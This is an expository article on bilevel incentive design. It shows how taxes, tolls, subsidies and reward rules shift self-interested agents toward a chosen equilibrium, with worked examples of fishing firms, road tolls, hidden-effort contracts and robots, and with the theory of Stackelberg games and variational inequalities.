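# Bilevel incentive design: changing agents' payoffs to bring about a chosen equilibrium

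## The designer's problem and a small example

Bilevel incentive design is the problem of choosing taxes, tolls, subsidies or promised payments so that a group of self-interested agents settles on an outcome the designer wants. The designer, who may be a tax authority, a road operator or an online platform, can't tell the agents what to do and can only change what an action is worth to the agent who takes it. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives carbon taxes and ride-hailing surge prices as everyday examples. The problem is called "bilevel" because it has one problem inside another. The designer looks for the best incentive, but to judge any single incentive, it must first work out how the agents would behave under it.

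A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how well each agent does under every combination of actions. A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no agent can gain by changing its action alone, but the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

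Most work on bilevel incentive design assumes that agents will play the equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, point out that the rationale for this assumption is disputed, particularly when a game has several equilibria. They prefer the weaker assumption that agents avoid any action that some other action always matches or beats.

### Two firms and a shared resource

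Suppose two firms draw on the same resource, say a fishing ground. Firm 1 takes x1 units and firm 2 takes x2. Each unit is worth 12 − x1 − x2 to the firm that takes it, because the ground yields less as the total catch rises. Firm i therefore earns

x_i (12 − x1 − x2).

This is its nominal payoff, what it receives without any incentive. The formula is a special case of a market model in Liu and colleagues' paper, where the firms' combined output lowers the price.

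With x2 fixed, one more unit earns firm 1 an additional 12 − x1 − x2 but lowers the value of each of the x1 units it already draws by 1. Firm 1 gains by drawing more until 12 − 2x1 − x2 = 0, so its best response is x1 = (12 − x2)/2. Firm 2's best response is symmetric, and both conditions hold only when each firm draws 4. Every unit is then worth 4, so each firm earns 16 and together they earn 32. The forecast is unusually safe in this game. A firm never gains by drawing more than 6, and once both firms know that, neither gains by drawing less than 3. Repeating this reasoning eliminates every amount except 4.

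The firms could do better. Their joint earnings depend only on the total draw X = x1 + x2 and equal X(12 − X), which is largest at X = 6. If each firm takes 3 units, each earns 18, for a total of 36. But this is not an equilibrium. Against a rival that takes 3, a firm does best by taking 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and cuts the rival's earnings to 13.5. If the firms only promised each other to take 3, each would have a reason to break the promise.

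The gap comes from an externality, which is the part of an action's effect that falls on agents other than the one taking it. When firm 1 draws another unit, firm 2's units also lose value, by x2 in total, and firm 1 has no reason to count that loss.

Suppose the designer charges a tax of p on every unit drawn. Firm i's payoff becomes x_i(12 − x1 − x2) − p·x_i, and the game with these new payoffs is the induced game. Given the other firm's draw x_j, firm i maximizes its payoff when 12 − p − 2x_i − x_j = 0. Solving the two firms' conditions gives (12 − p)/3 units each. The designer wants each firm to draw 3 units, so it sets p = 3.

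That figure equals the externality at the optimum, where one more unit drawn by one firm costs the other 3. A designer who measured the harm before introducing any tax, when both firms draw 4, would find it to be 4 and set the tax at 4, which is too high.

| Tax per unit | Draw per firm | Joint earnings | Tax revenue | Each firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
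| 4 | 2.67 | 35.56 | 21.33 | 7.11 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 24 | 4 |

Joint earnings in the table are before tax. The tax transfers 18 units of money from the firms to the designer, so the revenue does not count as a loss. The firms may see it differently, since each keeps 9 after tax, compared with 16 when there was no tax. If the designer gives each firm a fixed refund of 9, both end up with 18 and prefer the taxed arrangement to the untaxed one. The refund must be fixed. If the designer instead split the actual revenue equally, each firm would recover half of its own tax on every unit, the effective rate would fall to 1.5, and each firm's draw would rise to 3.5.

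The tax affects joint earnings only through the firms' response, a feature that carries over to much harder problems. Joint earnings are (x1 + x2)(12 − x1 − x2), which does not contain p. If each firm draws 4, joint earnings are 32 whatever the tax, so a designer who took the firms' behaviour as given would have no reason to prefer one tax to another. Starting from no tax, a small increase in p reduces each firm's draw by a third of that increase, and each unit left undrawn adds 4 to joint earnings, so with two firms joint earnings rise by 8/3 per unit of tax. Substituting the response (12 − p)/3 into the formula gives joint earnings as a function of the tax alone, 4(12 − p)(6 + p)/9, which peaks at p = 3.

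### The general problem

Liu and colleagues write the problem in a form that covers the two firms and a great deal else:

minimise f(θ, x*) over θ in Θ, subject to x* ∈ S(θ).

Here θ is the incentives and Θ is the set of incentives the designer may use, such as taxes between zero and some legal cap. The vector x* contains the agents' actions. S(θ) is the set of equilibria of the game that θ induces, and f is the loss the designer minimizes. For the two firms, θ is the tax p, f is the negative of their joint earnings, and S(p) contains a single point, at which each firm chooses (12 − p)/3. The upper level is the choice of θ, and the lower level is the agents' equilibrium problem.

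In an ordinary optimisation problem, one can check a constraint by plugging in numbers. Here the constraint is that x* be the outcome of a game, so the designer has to analyse that game to know which outcomes it can bring about. For instance, any split of 6 units between the firms earns 36, but a single tax rate for both firms can only produce equal draws. Getting the first firm to draw all 6 units and the second none would require no tax on the first and a tax of at least 6 on the second. In *Multi-level programming and development policy* (1977), Candler and Norton drew a similar lesson from a model of Mexican agriculture. They divided economic policy into a "behavioral" problem, forecasting how the economy reacts, and a "policy" problem, choosing among the outcomes, and solved the two together. They found that the usual frontier of what a country could technically produce may be quite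 irrelevant to policy, since it ignores what the producers want.

The objective f is the designer's own and need not be benevolent. A designer who wanted to maximize revenue would set p = 6 and collect 24, leaving joint earnings the same as with no tax. Joint earnings are also not always a sensible target. If 12 − X is a market price, as in Liu and colleagues' version, the tax of 3 helps two sellers behave like a cartel. A designer who also counted the buyers' gains would want more output and, because production is costless, would pay a subsidy of 6 per unit so that the firms supplied 12 in total.

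In the revenue case, θ enters f directly as well as through the agents' response. The same is true whenever payments are a real expense to the designer. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) study a designer who makes side payments to several agents, each solving its own planning problem, and they subtract a weighted cost of those payments from the designer's objective. This designer has to weigh the benefit of changing the agents' behaviour against the cost of the payments, which the designer taxing the two firms does not have to do.

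The general form also covers crowds. On a road network, no single driver noticeably affects anyone's travel time, so it makes little sense to track individual best responses. Liu and colleagues instead treat drivers as a continuous mass and use the corresponding equilibrium, which transport researchers call a Wardrop equilibrium. Among drivers making the same trip, every route in use has the same cost, and no unused route has a lower one. When a toll raises the cost of some routes, drivers switch routes until this is true again.

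Solving the formula requires specifying the order of moves and which equilibrium the agents reach if S(θ) contains several. A later section covers the choice of equilibrium. As for the order of moves, the designer announces θ and commits to it before the agents respond. This commitment is essential because waiving the tax after the firms have drawn 3 units each would not reduce joint earnings, but firms that expected a waiver would have drawn 4. Monderer and Tennenholtz state the requirement as two assumptions, that the designer can observe the actions on which payments depend and that the agents believe it will pay what it promised.

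### Changing a game and inventing one

Bilevel incentive design is easy to confuse with mechanism design, a larger and better-known economic theory of how to steer self-interested agents. In mechanism design, the designer writes the rules from scratch. An auctioneer, for example, decides what counts as a bid, who wins and what the winner pays. The central difficulty is private information. Only the bidders know what the object is worth to them, so the auctioneer looks for rules that make it in their interest to report it truthfully. In the fishing ground example, a regulator using mechanism design would ask each firm what a unit is worth to it, then assign quotas and fees by a formula announced in advance.

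In bilevel incentive design, agents such as fishing firms or drivers are already playing a game, and the designer can only add something to their payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the examples of a network manager who cannot simply change the communication protocols in a distributed system and a broker who cannot change the rules by which an auction house sells to the public. Their designer may pay agents but never charge them, so it is weaker than a tax authority. In *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026), a party that wants to influence transport operators may likewise promise transfers but may not forbid actions or redesign the game. Incentive design and mechanism design both require a designer who can commit. According to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), they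 differ because mechanism design gives the designer more control over the rules of interaction.

The formula above assumes the designer knows the agents' nominal payoffs, and the agents do not report them. A designer who does not know those payoffs has to learn about them by watching how agents respond to incentives. This differs from eliciting honest answers, though agents may try to mislead the designer in either case.

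### Origins

The corrective tax is much older than the mathematics. Arthur Pigou explained the reasoning for it in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou argued that industrialists attend to the private net product of an investment, while society has an interest in the social net product, which includes effects on other people. Pigou's examples include factory smoke and a game preserve whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land. The parties to a contract cannot close the gap between the two products themselves, because the person harmed is outside the contract, but the state can narrow it with "bounties and taxes". Pigou used a separate chapter for harm to rival producers of the same good, which is the case of the two firms. Pigou also doubted that payments are always enough. Where the relations between the people affected are very complex, as in laying out a town, the government may need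 direct control as well.

The order of moves comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, published in German in 1934 and in English translation in 2010. Stackelberg's leader was one of two competing firms. If firm 1 in the example could commit to its draw before firm 2 chose, it would take 6, firm 2 would respond with 3, and they would earn 18 and 9. Firm 1 would earn more than when they choose simultaneously, but their combined earnings would fall from 32 to 27. Whether the leader's advantage also benefits others depends on the leader's objective.

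Optimisation theorists arrived at the nested structure separately. In *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, Bracken and McGill (1973) studied problems, including certain types of games, whose constraints contain optimisation problems. They looked for properties that make the whole problem convex and so comparatively easy to solve.

A third line of work came from control engineers, who took up Stackelberg's game in the 1970s to split large control problems into layers, according to the survey *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012). Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, then connected that work to pricing and incentive problems in economics. They also clarified that "moving first" means announcing a strategy first, even if the leader acts last. A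 tax authority, for example, publishes a rate in advance and collects the tax after the firms have drawn. The leader can therefore use incentives that vary with what the agent does, which the next section covers. Luh, Olsder and Ho (1982) continued this work in *A control-theoretic view on incentives*. *Load Adaptive Pricing* (1982) applied it to electricity, analysing a scheme in which a utility sells power at real-time rates so that supply and demand respond to each other.

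The general problem is called a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints (MPEC). Luo, Pang and Ralph (1996) gave it an early book-length treatment in *Mathematical programs with equilibrium constraints*, where they describe MPECs as an extension of bilevel optimisation. In the simplest bilevel problem, a single agent optimises at the lower level, whereas an MPEC allows an equilibrium there, with several agents each optimising against the others. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) start from the same formulation in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*. In one version of their set-up, the designer adds a perturbation to the payoffs of a base game, and the players respond to the combined payoffs.

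## What the designer can pay for, and what each kind of payment can achieve

A designer can attach a payment only to something it observes. To tax the two fishing firms, it must know how many units each firm draws. An employer who cannot see how hard someone works has to pay for results. A designer that keeps records can pay for a sequence of actions. Laws and budgets further limit which payments a designer can use.

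### A price per unit

A single tax rate keeps the two firms' draws equal, but separate rates let the designer choose each draw. Firm i stops at x_i when 12 − p_i − 2x_i − x_j = 0, so the rate that supports any chosen pair of positive draws is p_i = 12 − 2x_i − x_j, which is a subsidy if it is negative. If the designer wants firm 1 to draw 4 units and firm 2 to draw 2, it charges firm 1 a rate of 2 per unit and firm 2 a rate of 4.

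*An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design* (Alpcan, Pavel and Stefanovic, 2010) uses prices in the same way in communication networks. The prices move the Nash equilibrium to the point of greatest welfare, or to a point that provides a required quality of service, in problems such as setting the transmission power of wireless devices.

A per-unit price alone affects both how much agents draw and how much money changes hands. Adding a constant, like the fixed refund in the fishing example, lets the designer use the rate to influence the draw and the constant to determine who pays whom.

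### A rule in place of a number

A rate plus a constant is a simple case of a rule that maps observed actions to payments. Ho and colleagues called the general problem, in which the leader announces the rule first but acts last, a "reversed" Stackelberg problem. Later researchers call it a reverse Stackelberg game.

An example in the 2012 survey by Groot and colleagues shows how much a designer can gain by announcing a rule instead of a fixed value. The designer picks a number v and the agent picks a number y. The designer's loss is (y − 5)² + v², so its ideal is y = 5 and v = 0. The agent's cost is v² + y² − vy. If the designer announces a fixed v, the agent responds with y = v/2. The designer's best choice is then v = 2, which leads the agent to pick y = 1 and gives the designer a loss of 20. If the designer instead announces the rule v = 2y − 10, the agent's cost becomes 3y² − 30y + 100,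 which is lowest at y = 5. The rule then sets v to 0, and the designer's loss is zero.

The agent's cost is much higher under the rule, at 25, compared with 3 when the designer announced v = 2. An agent who could refuse to take part might do so. Groot and colleagues note that contract theory in economics includes this option, but the basic reverse Stackelberg game does not. The rule also contains a threat. If the agent chose y = 0, the designer would have to set v = −10, which would cost the agent 100 but would also raise the designer's loss from 25 to 125. Ho and colleagues warned that agents may not believe a threat that hurts the party making it.

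To find a rule of this kind, the designer usually fixes the target first. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) gives two conditions the rule must then meet. The agent's best action under the rule must be the target action, and the rule must respond to that action with the designer's target decision. Geometrically, the pairs (v, y) that the agent likes at least as much as the target form a region, and the rule must pass through the target without touching any other point of that region. In the example, the region is an ellipse, and v = 2y − 10 is its tangent at the target.

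Much of the theory concerns when a straight-line, or affine, rule is enough. Zheng and Basar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, took a geometric approach to this question for games with partial information. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016), in *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games*, dropped the earlier requirement that the agent's cost be smooth. When the designer's decision is a single number and neither side faces limits on its choices, their result essentially has two conditions. Take the region of outcomes the agent likes at least as much as the target, and fill in any dents. Some line or plane must touch this region only at the target, and the designer's decision must affect the agent's cost there. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) extends the existence results to hierarchies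 in which players at the middle levels follow one player and lead another.

Without such structure, the problem is at least strongly NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large instances quickly. Groot and colleagues show this by noting that the leader's rule can be a constant, so the reverse Stackelberg game includes the ordinary Stackelberg game as a special case.

### The cheapest rule when payments are money

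Money makes the problem easier, because a payment simply adds to the agent's nominal cost and the designer can reshape that cost as it likes. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, give an explicit formula. Let ℓ_i be agent i's nominal cost, t the list of target actions, and u_i the amount the designer wants agent i to pay at the target. Their rule charges agent i

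γ_i(x_i) = u_i + p_i (x_i − t_i), where p_i = −∂ℓ_i/∂x_i at the target.

The slope is minus the agent's marginal nominal cost at the target. Their lemma states that this rule induces the target and, whatever action an agent takes, charges no more than any other suitable rule. A suitable rule induces the target, charges u_i there, depends only on the agent's own action, and is smooth and convex, so its slope never falls as the action increases.

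The proof starts at the target, where each agent's total marginal cost, ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i + p_i, is zero, so no agent gains by moving. Any other suitable rule must have the same slope and value there as the affine rule. The affine rule is therefore tangent to the other rule, which is convex and so never lies below it.

The lemma assumes that the designer observes the actions and knows the nominal costs, that these costs are smooth, and that the target lies strictly inside the range of possible actions. It also assumes that the costs satisfy diagonal strict convexity. Roughly, this means each agent's marginal cost rises fast enough in its own action, relative to the influence of the others, that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Adding a convex charge preserves this condition.

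The fishing example meets these conditions. At 3 units each, a firm's marginal nominal cost is −3, so the slope of the charge is 3, the same as the tax found earlier. If the designer wants no money to change hands at the target, it charges 3(x_i − 3). A firm that draws 4 units then pays 3, and one that draws 2 receives 3. The curved rule 3(x_i − 3) + (x_i − 3)² also induces 3 units, but under it a firm that draws 4 pays 4, and one that draws 2 receives 2.

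"Cheapest" here means cheapest for the agent. All suitable rules charge the same at the target, so the affine rule saves no one money if everyone plays the equilibrium. It makes a difference when an agent deviates, and a designer who pays subsidies would then pay the most under this rule. A nonconvex rule can charge less than the affine rule. For example, a flat fine of 3 for drawing more than 3 units also induces the target, since a firm gains at most 2.25 by exceeding that limit while its rival respects it. For a draw of 5, the fine is half of what the affine rule charges. The lemma does not cover this fine because its sudden jump makes it neither smooth nor convex. The designer never collects the fine in equilibrium, and a later section discusses promised payments that are also never made in equilibrium.

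To use the affine rule, the designer only needs to observe each agent separately and know its marginal cost at the target. A later section covers how Vasileiou and colleagues estimate that cost when the designer does not know it.

### Payments for results when effort is hidden

All these rules require the designer to see the agent's action. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) extends reverse Stackelberg rules to systems that evolve over many stages, and it distinguishes its fully observed setting from "hidden-action contracting" for this reason. In hidden-action problems, which economists call moral hazard, the agent acts after signing the contract, and the designer sees only a result that depends partly on luck.

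Suppose effort costs an agent 2 and raises the chance that a project succeeds from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent cares only about its expected pay minus the cost of effort. The designer pays b after a success and w after a failure. The agent makes the effort if

0.8b + 0.2w − 2 ≥ 0.3b + 0.7w,

which simplifies to b − w ≥ 4. If payments cannot be negative, a restriction known as limited liability, the cheapest choice is w = 0 and b = 4. The expected payment is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the agent keeps 1.2 above the cost of its effort. It could also have made no effort and collected 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the designer has to leave it at least that much.

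A designer who could observe effort would pay just 2 for it. The extra 1.2 in expected pay comes from hidden effort combined with the ban on fines. If the designer could fine the agent 1.2 after a failure and pay 2.8 after a success, expected pay would again be 2, and the gap of 4 between the two payments would still motivate the agent. An agent who disliked risk would need to be paid more, because its pay would depend on luck.

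The extra cost can also change which outcome the designer chooses. If success is worth V to the designer, effort adds 0.5V and costs the agent 2, so it is worthwhile overall when V exceeds 4. But the designer must pay 3.2, and will do so only if V exceeds 6.4. When V is between 4 and 6.4, the agent does not make the effort even though it would be worthwhile overall.

With several agents, the designer may see only their combined output. Suppose two partners exert efforts e1 and e2 and produce e1 + e2, and partner i's effort costs that partner e_i²/2. An extra unit of effort yields one unit of output, so each partner should work until the marginal cost of effort is 1, at e_i = 1. If they split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces and stops at e_i = 1/2. Output net of effort costs is then 0.75, compared with a possible 1. Changing the shares does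 not help, because both partners would need a full share and the shares add up to one. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed more generally that when output responds smoothly to effort, no rule that divides all of the output, and no more, among the team makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium. The equal split of tax revenue between the fishing firms weakened the tax for much the same reason.

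Holmström's remedy brings in an outsider who can absorb a surplus or a shortfall. Suppose the outsider takes all the output and pays each partner total output minus 1. Each partner receives the full value of its extra effort, so it chooses e_i = 1. Output is 2, each partner gets 1, and the outsider breaks even. If output fell to 1, the partners would get nothing and the outsider would keep all of it. The designer can play this role, but because it would profit when the team does badly, it should have no way to disrupt the work.

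Team members may also know more about each other than the designer does. *Incentives in Networked Teams*, by Li and Xiong, models agents who prepare, observe some of their peers' preparation, and then decide whether to continue working. When the agents' efforts are substitutes, the incentives depend only on the number of active agents, but when efforts are complements, who observes whom can also matter.

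### When the right instrument is missing

Often the designer knows which incentives would be ideal but cannot use them. A road operator might be able to toll a motorway but not the streets beside it. Economists call the best result achievable under such a restriction second-best, and the unrestricted optimum first-best.

Suppose 12,000 drivers make the same trip and can choose among three roads. Roads A and B each take one minute for every thousand drivers using them. Road C takes six minutes plus one minute for every thousand drivers using it. A toll is measured by the extra minutes of travel a driver would accept to avoid paying it. Drivers spread out until travel time plus toll is the same on every road in use.

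| Toll | Thousands on A | Thousands on B | Thousands on C | Total travel time (thousand driver-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 | 72 |
| 3 on A and on B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 66 |
| 1.5 on A only | 5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 70.5 |
| 3.6 on A only | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 73.44 |

Tolling A and B achieves the first-best total of 66. If the operator can toll only A, half of the drivers who leave A move to B, which is already crowded. Total travel time under a toll of τ on A is 72 − 2τ + 2τ²/3, which is lowest at τ = 1.5. This second-best toll achieves a quarter of the possible saving.

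It is also far below the externality on road A. When A carries x thousand drivers, another thousand delays all of them by a minute, so the externality is x minutes per added driver. The last row of the table sets the toll equal to that externality, at 3.6, and the result is worse than with no toll. Charging for the harm on one road helps only if the drivers who leave it cause less harm elsewhere. A designer with restricted instruments therefore has to calculate how agents will respond across the whole system, not just measure the externality where it can charge.

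The form of a payment can also be a restriction. In *Optimal Bilevel Lottery Design for Multiagent Systems* (2023), the designer offers a lottery reward, but the resulting equilibrium may not be socially optimal. The paper proposes adding perturbations to the lottery and finding the smallest reward that, together with them, produces the socially optimal payoff.

A budget that falls slightly short can make an incentive fail completely. In the hidden-effort example, a payment of 4 for a success is enough to induce effort, but a designer who can pay at most 3.9 gets none.

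### Payments that depend on what happened before

When an interaction continues indefinitely, the designer can pay agents according to the states the system passes through. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) call this equilibrium design in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*. In their model, agents repeatedly move at the same time, and each wants the highest long-run average payoff. The designer has a fixed total budget for rewards, each assigned to one agent in one state, and the agent collects the reward whenever the system visits that state. The designer's goal is a condition on the whole course of play, written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "the robots do not keep colliding forever".

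In one example, two robots carry out repeated errands between corners of a small grid. Each robot has two equally short routes, so in some equilibria they keep meeting on the same square and in others they never do. The designer adds a reward of 1 to two of the moves along one route for the first robot, and to two of the moves along the other route for the second. This raises each robot's best average payoff from 1/2 to 1, and the robots now keep to separate routes in every equilibrium.

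These rewards depend only on the current state. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) also lets payments depend on past states. A reward machine has a finite memory, reads the sequence of states and determines each payment. In the paper's example, a robot should carry goods from a loading point to a delivery point through the left corridor, because the right one is under maintenance. The designer gains 1 when the robot uses the left corridor and 2 when it reaches the delivery point, and can pay at most 1 per step. The robot has no preferences, so without payments it might move back and forth between the loading point and the right corridor forever, which earns the designer nothing.

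Paying 1 for every arrival at the delivery point would get the goods delivered, but the robot might still take the right corridor. Each three-step round trip would then earn the designer 2 − 1 = 1, an average of 1/3 per step. A machine that records which corridor the robot took can pay only for deliveries made through the left one, which raises the designer's worst equilibrium average to 2/3. If it pays only after every second such delivery, the average is 5/6. Paying after every k-th delivery gives 1 − 1/(3k), which approaches 1 without reaching it, so there is no best machine and Najib and Perelli look for approximately optimal ones. These savings depend on deliveries costing the robot nothing. If each delivery had an extra cost for the robot, the payments would have to cover it on average.

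Memory also lets agents take turns. Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, in *Incentive Design for Rational Agents*, describe two firms on a river. Each round, a firm earns 0.4 if it discharges untreated waste water and 0.2 if it treats the water first. The river can carry away one firm's waste but not both. If the tax depends only on the current state, a regulator who wants to keep the water clean must either always tax the same firm, which seems unfair, or tax both, which gives up profit unnecessarily. A tax that alternates between the firms lets each discharge untreated waste every other round and earn 0.3 on average. However, the firms' formal goals in the example depend on their worst round, so this gain in average profit doesn't count toward them.

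Finding such schemes can take a lot of computation. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a good enough scheme exists. The first two rows come from Gutierrez and colleagues, the third from Najib and Perelli, and the last two from Hyland and colleagues. The columns separate the case where the designer needs only one equilibrium to be good from the case where every equilibrium must be good.

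| Payments and goals | One equilibrium must be good | Every equilibrium must be good |
|---|---|---|
| State-based rewards, any goal in linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| State-based rewards, goals about what recurs forever | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Reward machines, designer's long-run average (approximate) | coNP-hard, in Δ₂ᴾ | NP-hard, in Δ₂ᴾ |
| State-based incentives, agents with graded temporal goals | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
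| History-based incentives, agents with graded temporal goals | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, in 3EXPTIME |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in general. Σ₂ᴾ and Δ₂ᴾ lie just above NP. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time. In 2EXPTIME, the running time can grow as the exponential of an exponential, and 3EXPTIME adds another exponential.

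The agents in the first three rows maximise an average, while those in the last two pursue goals that are logical formulas, which make even checking an equilibrium computationally very hard. The jump between the third and fourth rows therefore doesn't show that state-based incentives are harder to design than reward machines. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison because their agents have the same kind of goal. Memory makes no difference to the complexity class if one good equilibrium is enough. If every equilibrium must be good, the best known method for history-based incentives may need an extra exponential, although Hyland and colleagues have not shown that this is unavoidable. They also point out that state-based schemes are easier to run and explain, and suggest using them wherever they are sufficient.

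## How the equilibrium moves when incentives change

A designer improving an existing tax needs to know which way the equilibrium moves, and how fast, when the tax changes slightly. For the two fishing firms, solving a pair of equations by hand gave the answer. With hundreds of agents, or with limits on what each can do, the designer needs a general description of equilibrium that it can differentiate.

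### Equilibrium as a single inequality

Suppose a few large agents each choose a number. Let v_i(x, θ) be agent i's marginal payoff in the induced game, the rate at which its payoff rises when it raises its own action slightly and the others stay put. For the fishing firms, v_i = 12 − p − 2x_i − x_j. An agent that can move both ways stops where v_i = 0. An agent at a limit may stop elsewhere, since a firm that draws nothing cannot draw less, even if its marginal payoff is negative. One condition covers both cases. The actions x* are an equilibrium if

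v_1(x*, θ)(x_1 − x*_1) + … + v_n(x*, θ)(x_n − x*_n) ≤ 0 for every feasible x.

This is called a variational inequality. Each term approximates, to first order, agent i's gain from moving from x*_i to x_i. The condition must also hold when x differs from x* in only one agent's action, so no agent can gain by moving alone. With a tax of 13, for example, both firms draw nothing and both marginal payoffs are −1. The sum is then −x1 − x2, which is never positive.

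*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) gives conditions under which the solutions of the variational inequality are the Nash equilibria. Each agent's action set must be closed and convex, and its payoff must be smooth and concave in its own action. Without concavity, an agent might still gain from a large change in its action even when no small change would help.

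Maximising a single function, 12(x1 + x2) − x1² − x2² − x1x2 − p(x1 + x2), also gives the fishing equilibrium, because its derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are the two firms' marginal payoffs. Such a function, called a potential, exists only when any two agents affect each other's marginal payoffs equally. The variational inequality does not require this symmetry.

For a continuum of drivers, let q_r be the number on route r and c_r(q) the travel time plus toll there. The Wardrop condition, that every route in use is a cheapest one, becomes

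Σ_r c_r(q*)(q_r − q*_r) ≥ 0 for every way q of distributing the same drivers.

The sign is reversed because drivers minimise their costs. The costs stay fixed at their equilibrium values because no single driver can change them. *Sensitivity of Wardrop Equilibria* (2020) credits this form to Smith (1979) and Dafermos (1980). With 10,000 drivers instead of 12,000 on the three roads from the previous section, roads A and B carry 5,000 each and take 5 minutes, while the empty road C takes 6. If q_C thousand drivers move to C at these travel times, the sum is q_C(6 − 5), which is never negative.

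Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, compare the two inequalities in games where an agent's cost depends on its own action and the population average. The inequalities differ only because a large agent counts its own effect on the average, while a Wardrop agent ignores it. If actions stay within fixed bounds, the distance between the two equilibria shrinks as the population grows. The gap also shrinks in the fishing ground. Without a tax, identical firms that ignored their own effect on the value of the catch would draw 12 units in total, at which point a unit is worth nothing. N firms that count this effect draw 12N/(N + 1) units in total, which is 8 for two firms, 10.9 for ten and 11.9 for a hundred.

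### When there is only one equilibrium

The designer can treat the equilibrium as a function of the incentives only if each incentive produces exactly one. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists when action sets are closed, bounded and convex and each payoff is continuous and concave in the agent's own action. For uniqueness, Rosen added a condition called diagonal strict concavity, or diagonal strict convexity when agents minimise costs. It requires positive weights r_1, …, r_n such that, for any two different lists of actions x and y,

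Σ_i r_i (v_i(x) − v_i(y))(x_i − y_i) < 0.

To prove uniqueness, suppose x and y are both equilibria, and take all the weights to be 1. The variational inequality at x, applied to the point y, gives v(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0. The inequality at y, applied to x, gives v(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0. Adding the two gives (v(x) − v(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0, which contradicts Rosen's condition unless x = y. The same argument works for other positive weights, because each agent's own part of the inequality still holds after multiplication by a positive number.

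A strongly monotone game meets a stricter condition, in which the weights are all 1 and the sum is at most −α‖x − y‖² for some α > 0. This guarantees an equilibrium even when actions are unbounded, and α limits how far the equilibrium can move when incentives change. In the fishing example, if the two lists of draws differ by d1 and d2, the sum is

−2d1² − 2d1d2 − 2d2² = −(d1² + d2²) − (d1 + d2)²,

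so α = 1. When payoffs are smooth, the general test uses D_x v, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of agent j's action on agent i's marginal payoff. The game is strongly monotone if the average of this matrix and its transpose has only negative eigenvalues, bounded away from zero.

Rosen's weights help when influence runs mostly one way. Suppose an upstream firm's action lowers a downstream firm's marginal payoff by 3 per unit, the downstream firm has no effect upstream, and each firm's own action lowers its own marginal payoff by 1 per unit. The equilibrium is unique because the upstream firm's best action doesn't depend on the downstream firm's, and the downstream firm has a single best response to it. But the unweighted test fails because one of its eigenvalues, 0.5 and −2.5, is positive. Giving the upstream firm a weight of 3 and the downstream firm a weight of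 1 satisfies Rosen's condition.

Checking either condition can be hard. If payoffs are quadratic, D_x v is the same everywhere and one eigenvalue calculation is enough. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking whether a game with polynomial payoffs is monotone is strongly NP-hard once some payoff has degree 3 or more in the agent's own action. The paper also provides a sequence of increasingly powerful tests, each solvable in polynomial time. Almost every monotone game eventually passes one, although later tests require more computation.

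Agents may not reach an equilibrium even if it is unique. With three firms on the fishing ground and no tax, the game is still strongly monotone, and each firm draws 3 in equilibrium. But if all three start at zero and repeatedly switch to their best responses simultaneously, they alternate forever between drawing 6 each and drawing nothing. If they instead move gradually and continuously towards their best responses, they settle at 3. Parise and Ozdaglar prove this convergence for strongly monotone games in which costs are quadratic in each agent's own action, and they give counterexamples showing that simultaneous switching can fail to converge.

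### Differentiating the equilibrium

Suppose every agent's action lies strictly inside its limits. Then all marginal payoffs are zero at the equilibrium, and they remain zero as the incentives change slightly and the equilibrium moves with them:

v(x*(θ), θ) = 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

D_x v · dx*/dθ + D_θ v = 0,

where D_θ v is the direct effect of the incentives on marginal payoffs. If D_x v has an inverse, then

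dx*/dθ = −[D_x v]^(−1) D_θ v.

Liu and colleagues state this as a lemma for games without constraints. Strong monotonicity ensures that the inverse exists.

For the two firms with a common tax, D_x v is [[−2, −1], [−1, −2]], and D_θ v is (−1, −1), because the tax lowers each marginal payoff one for one. Each firm's response r satisfies −2r − r = 1, so r = −1/3, which matches the derivative of the explicit solution (12 − p)/3 with respect to p.

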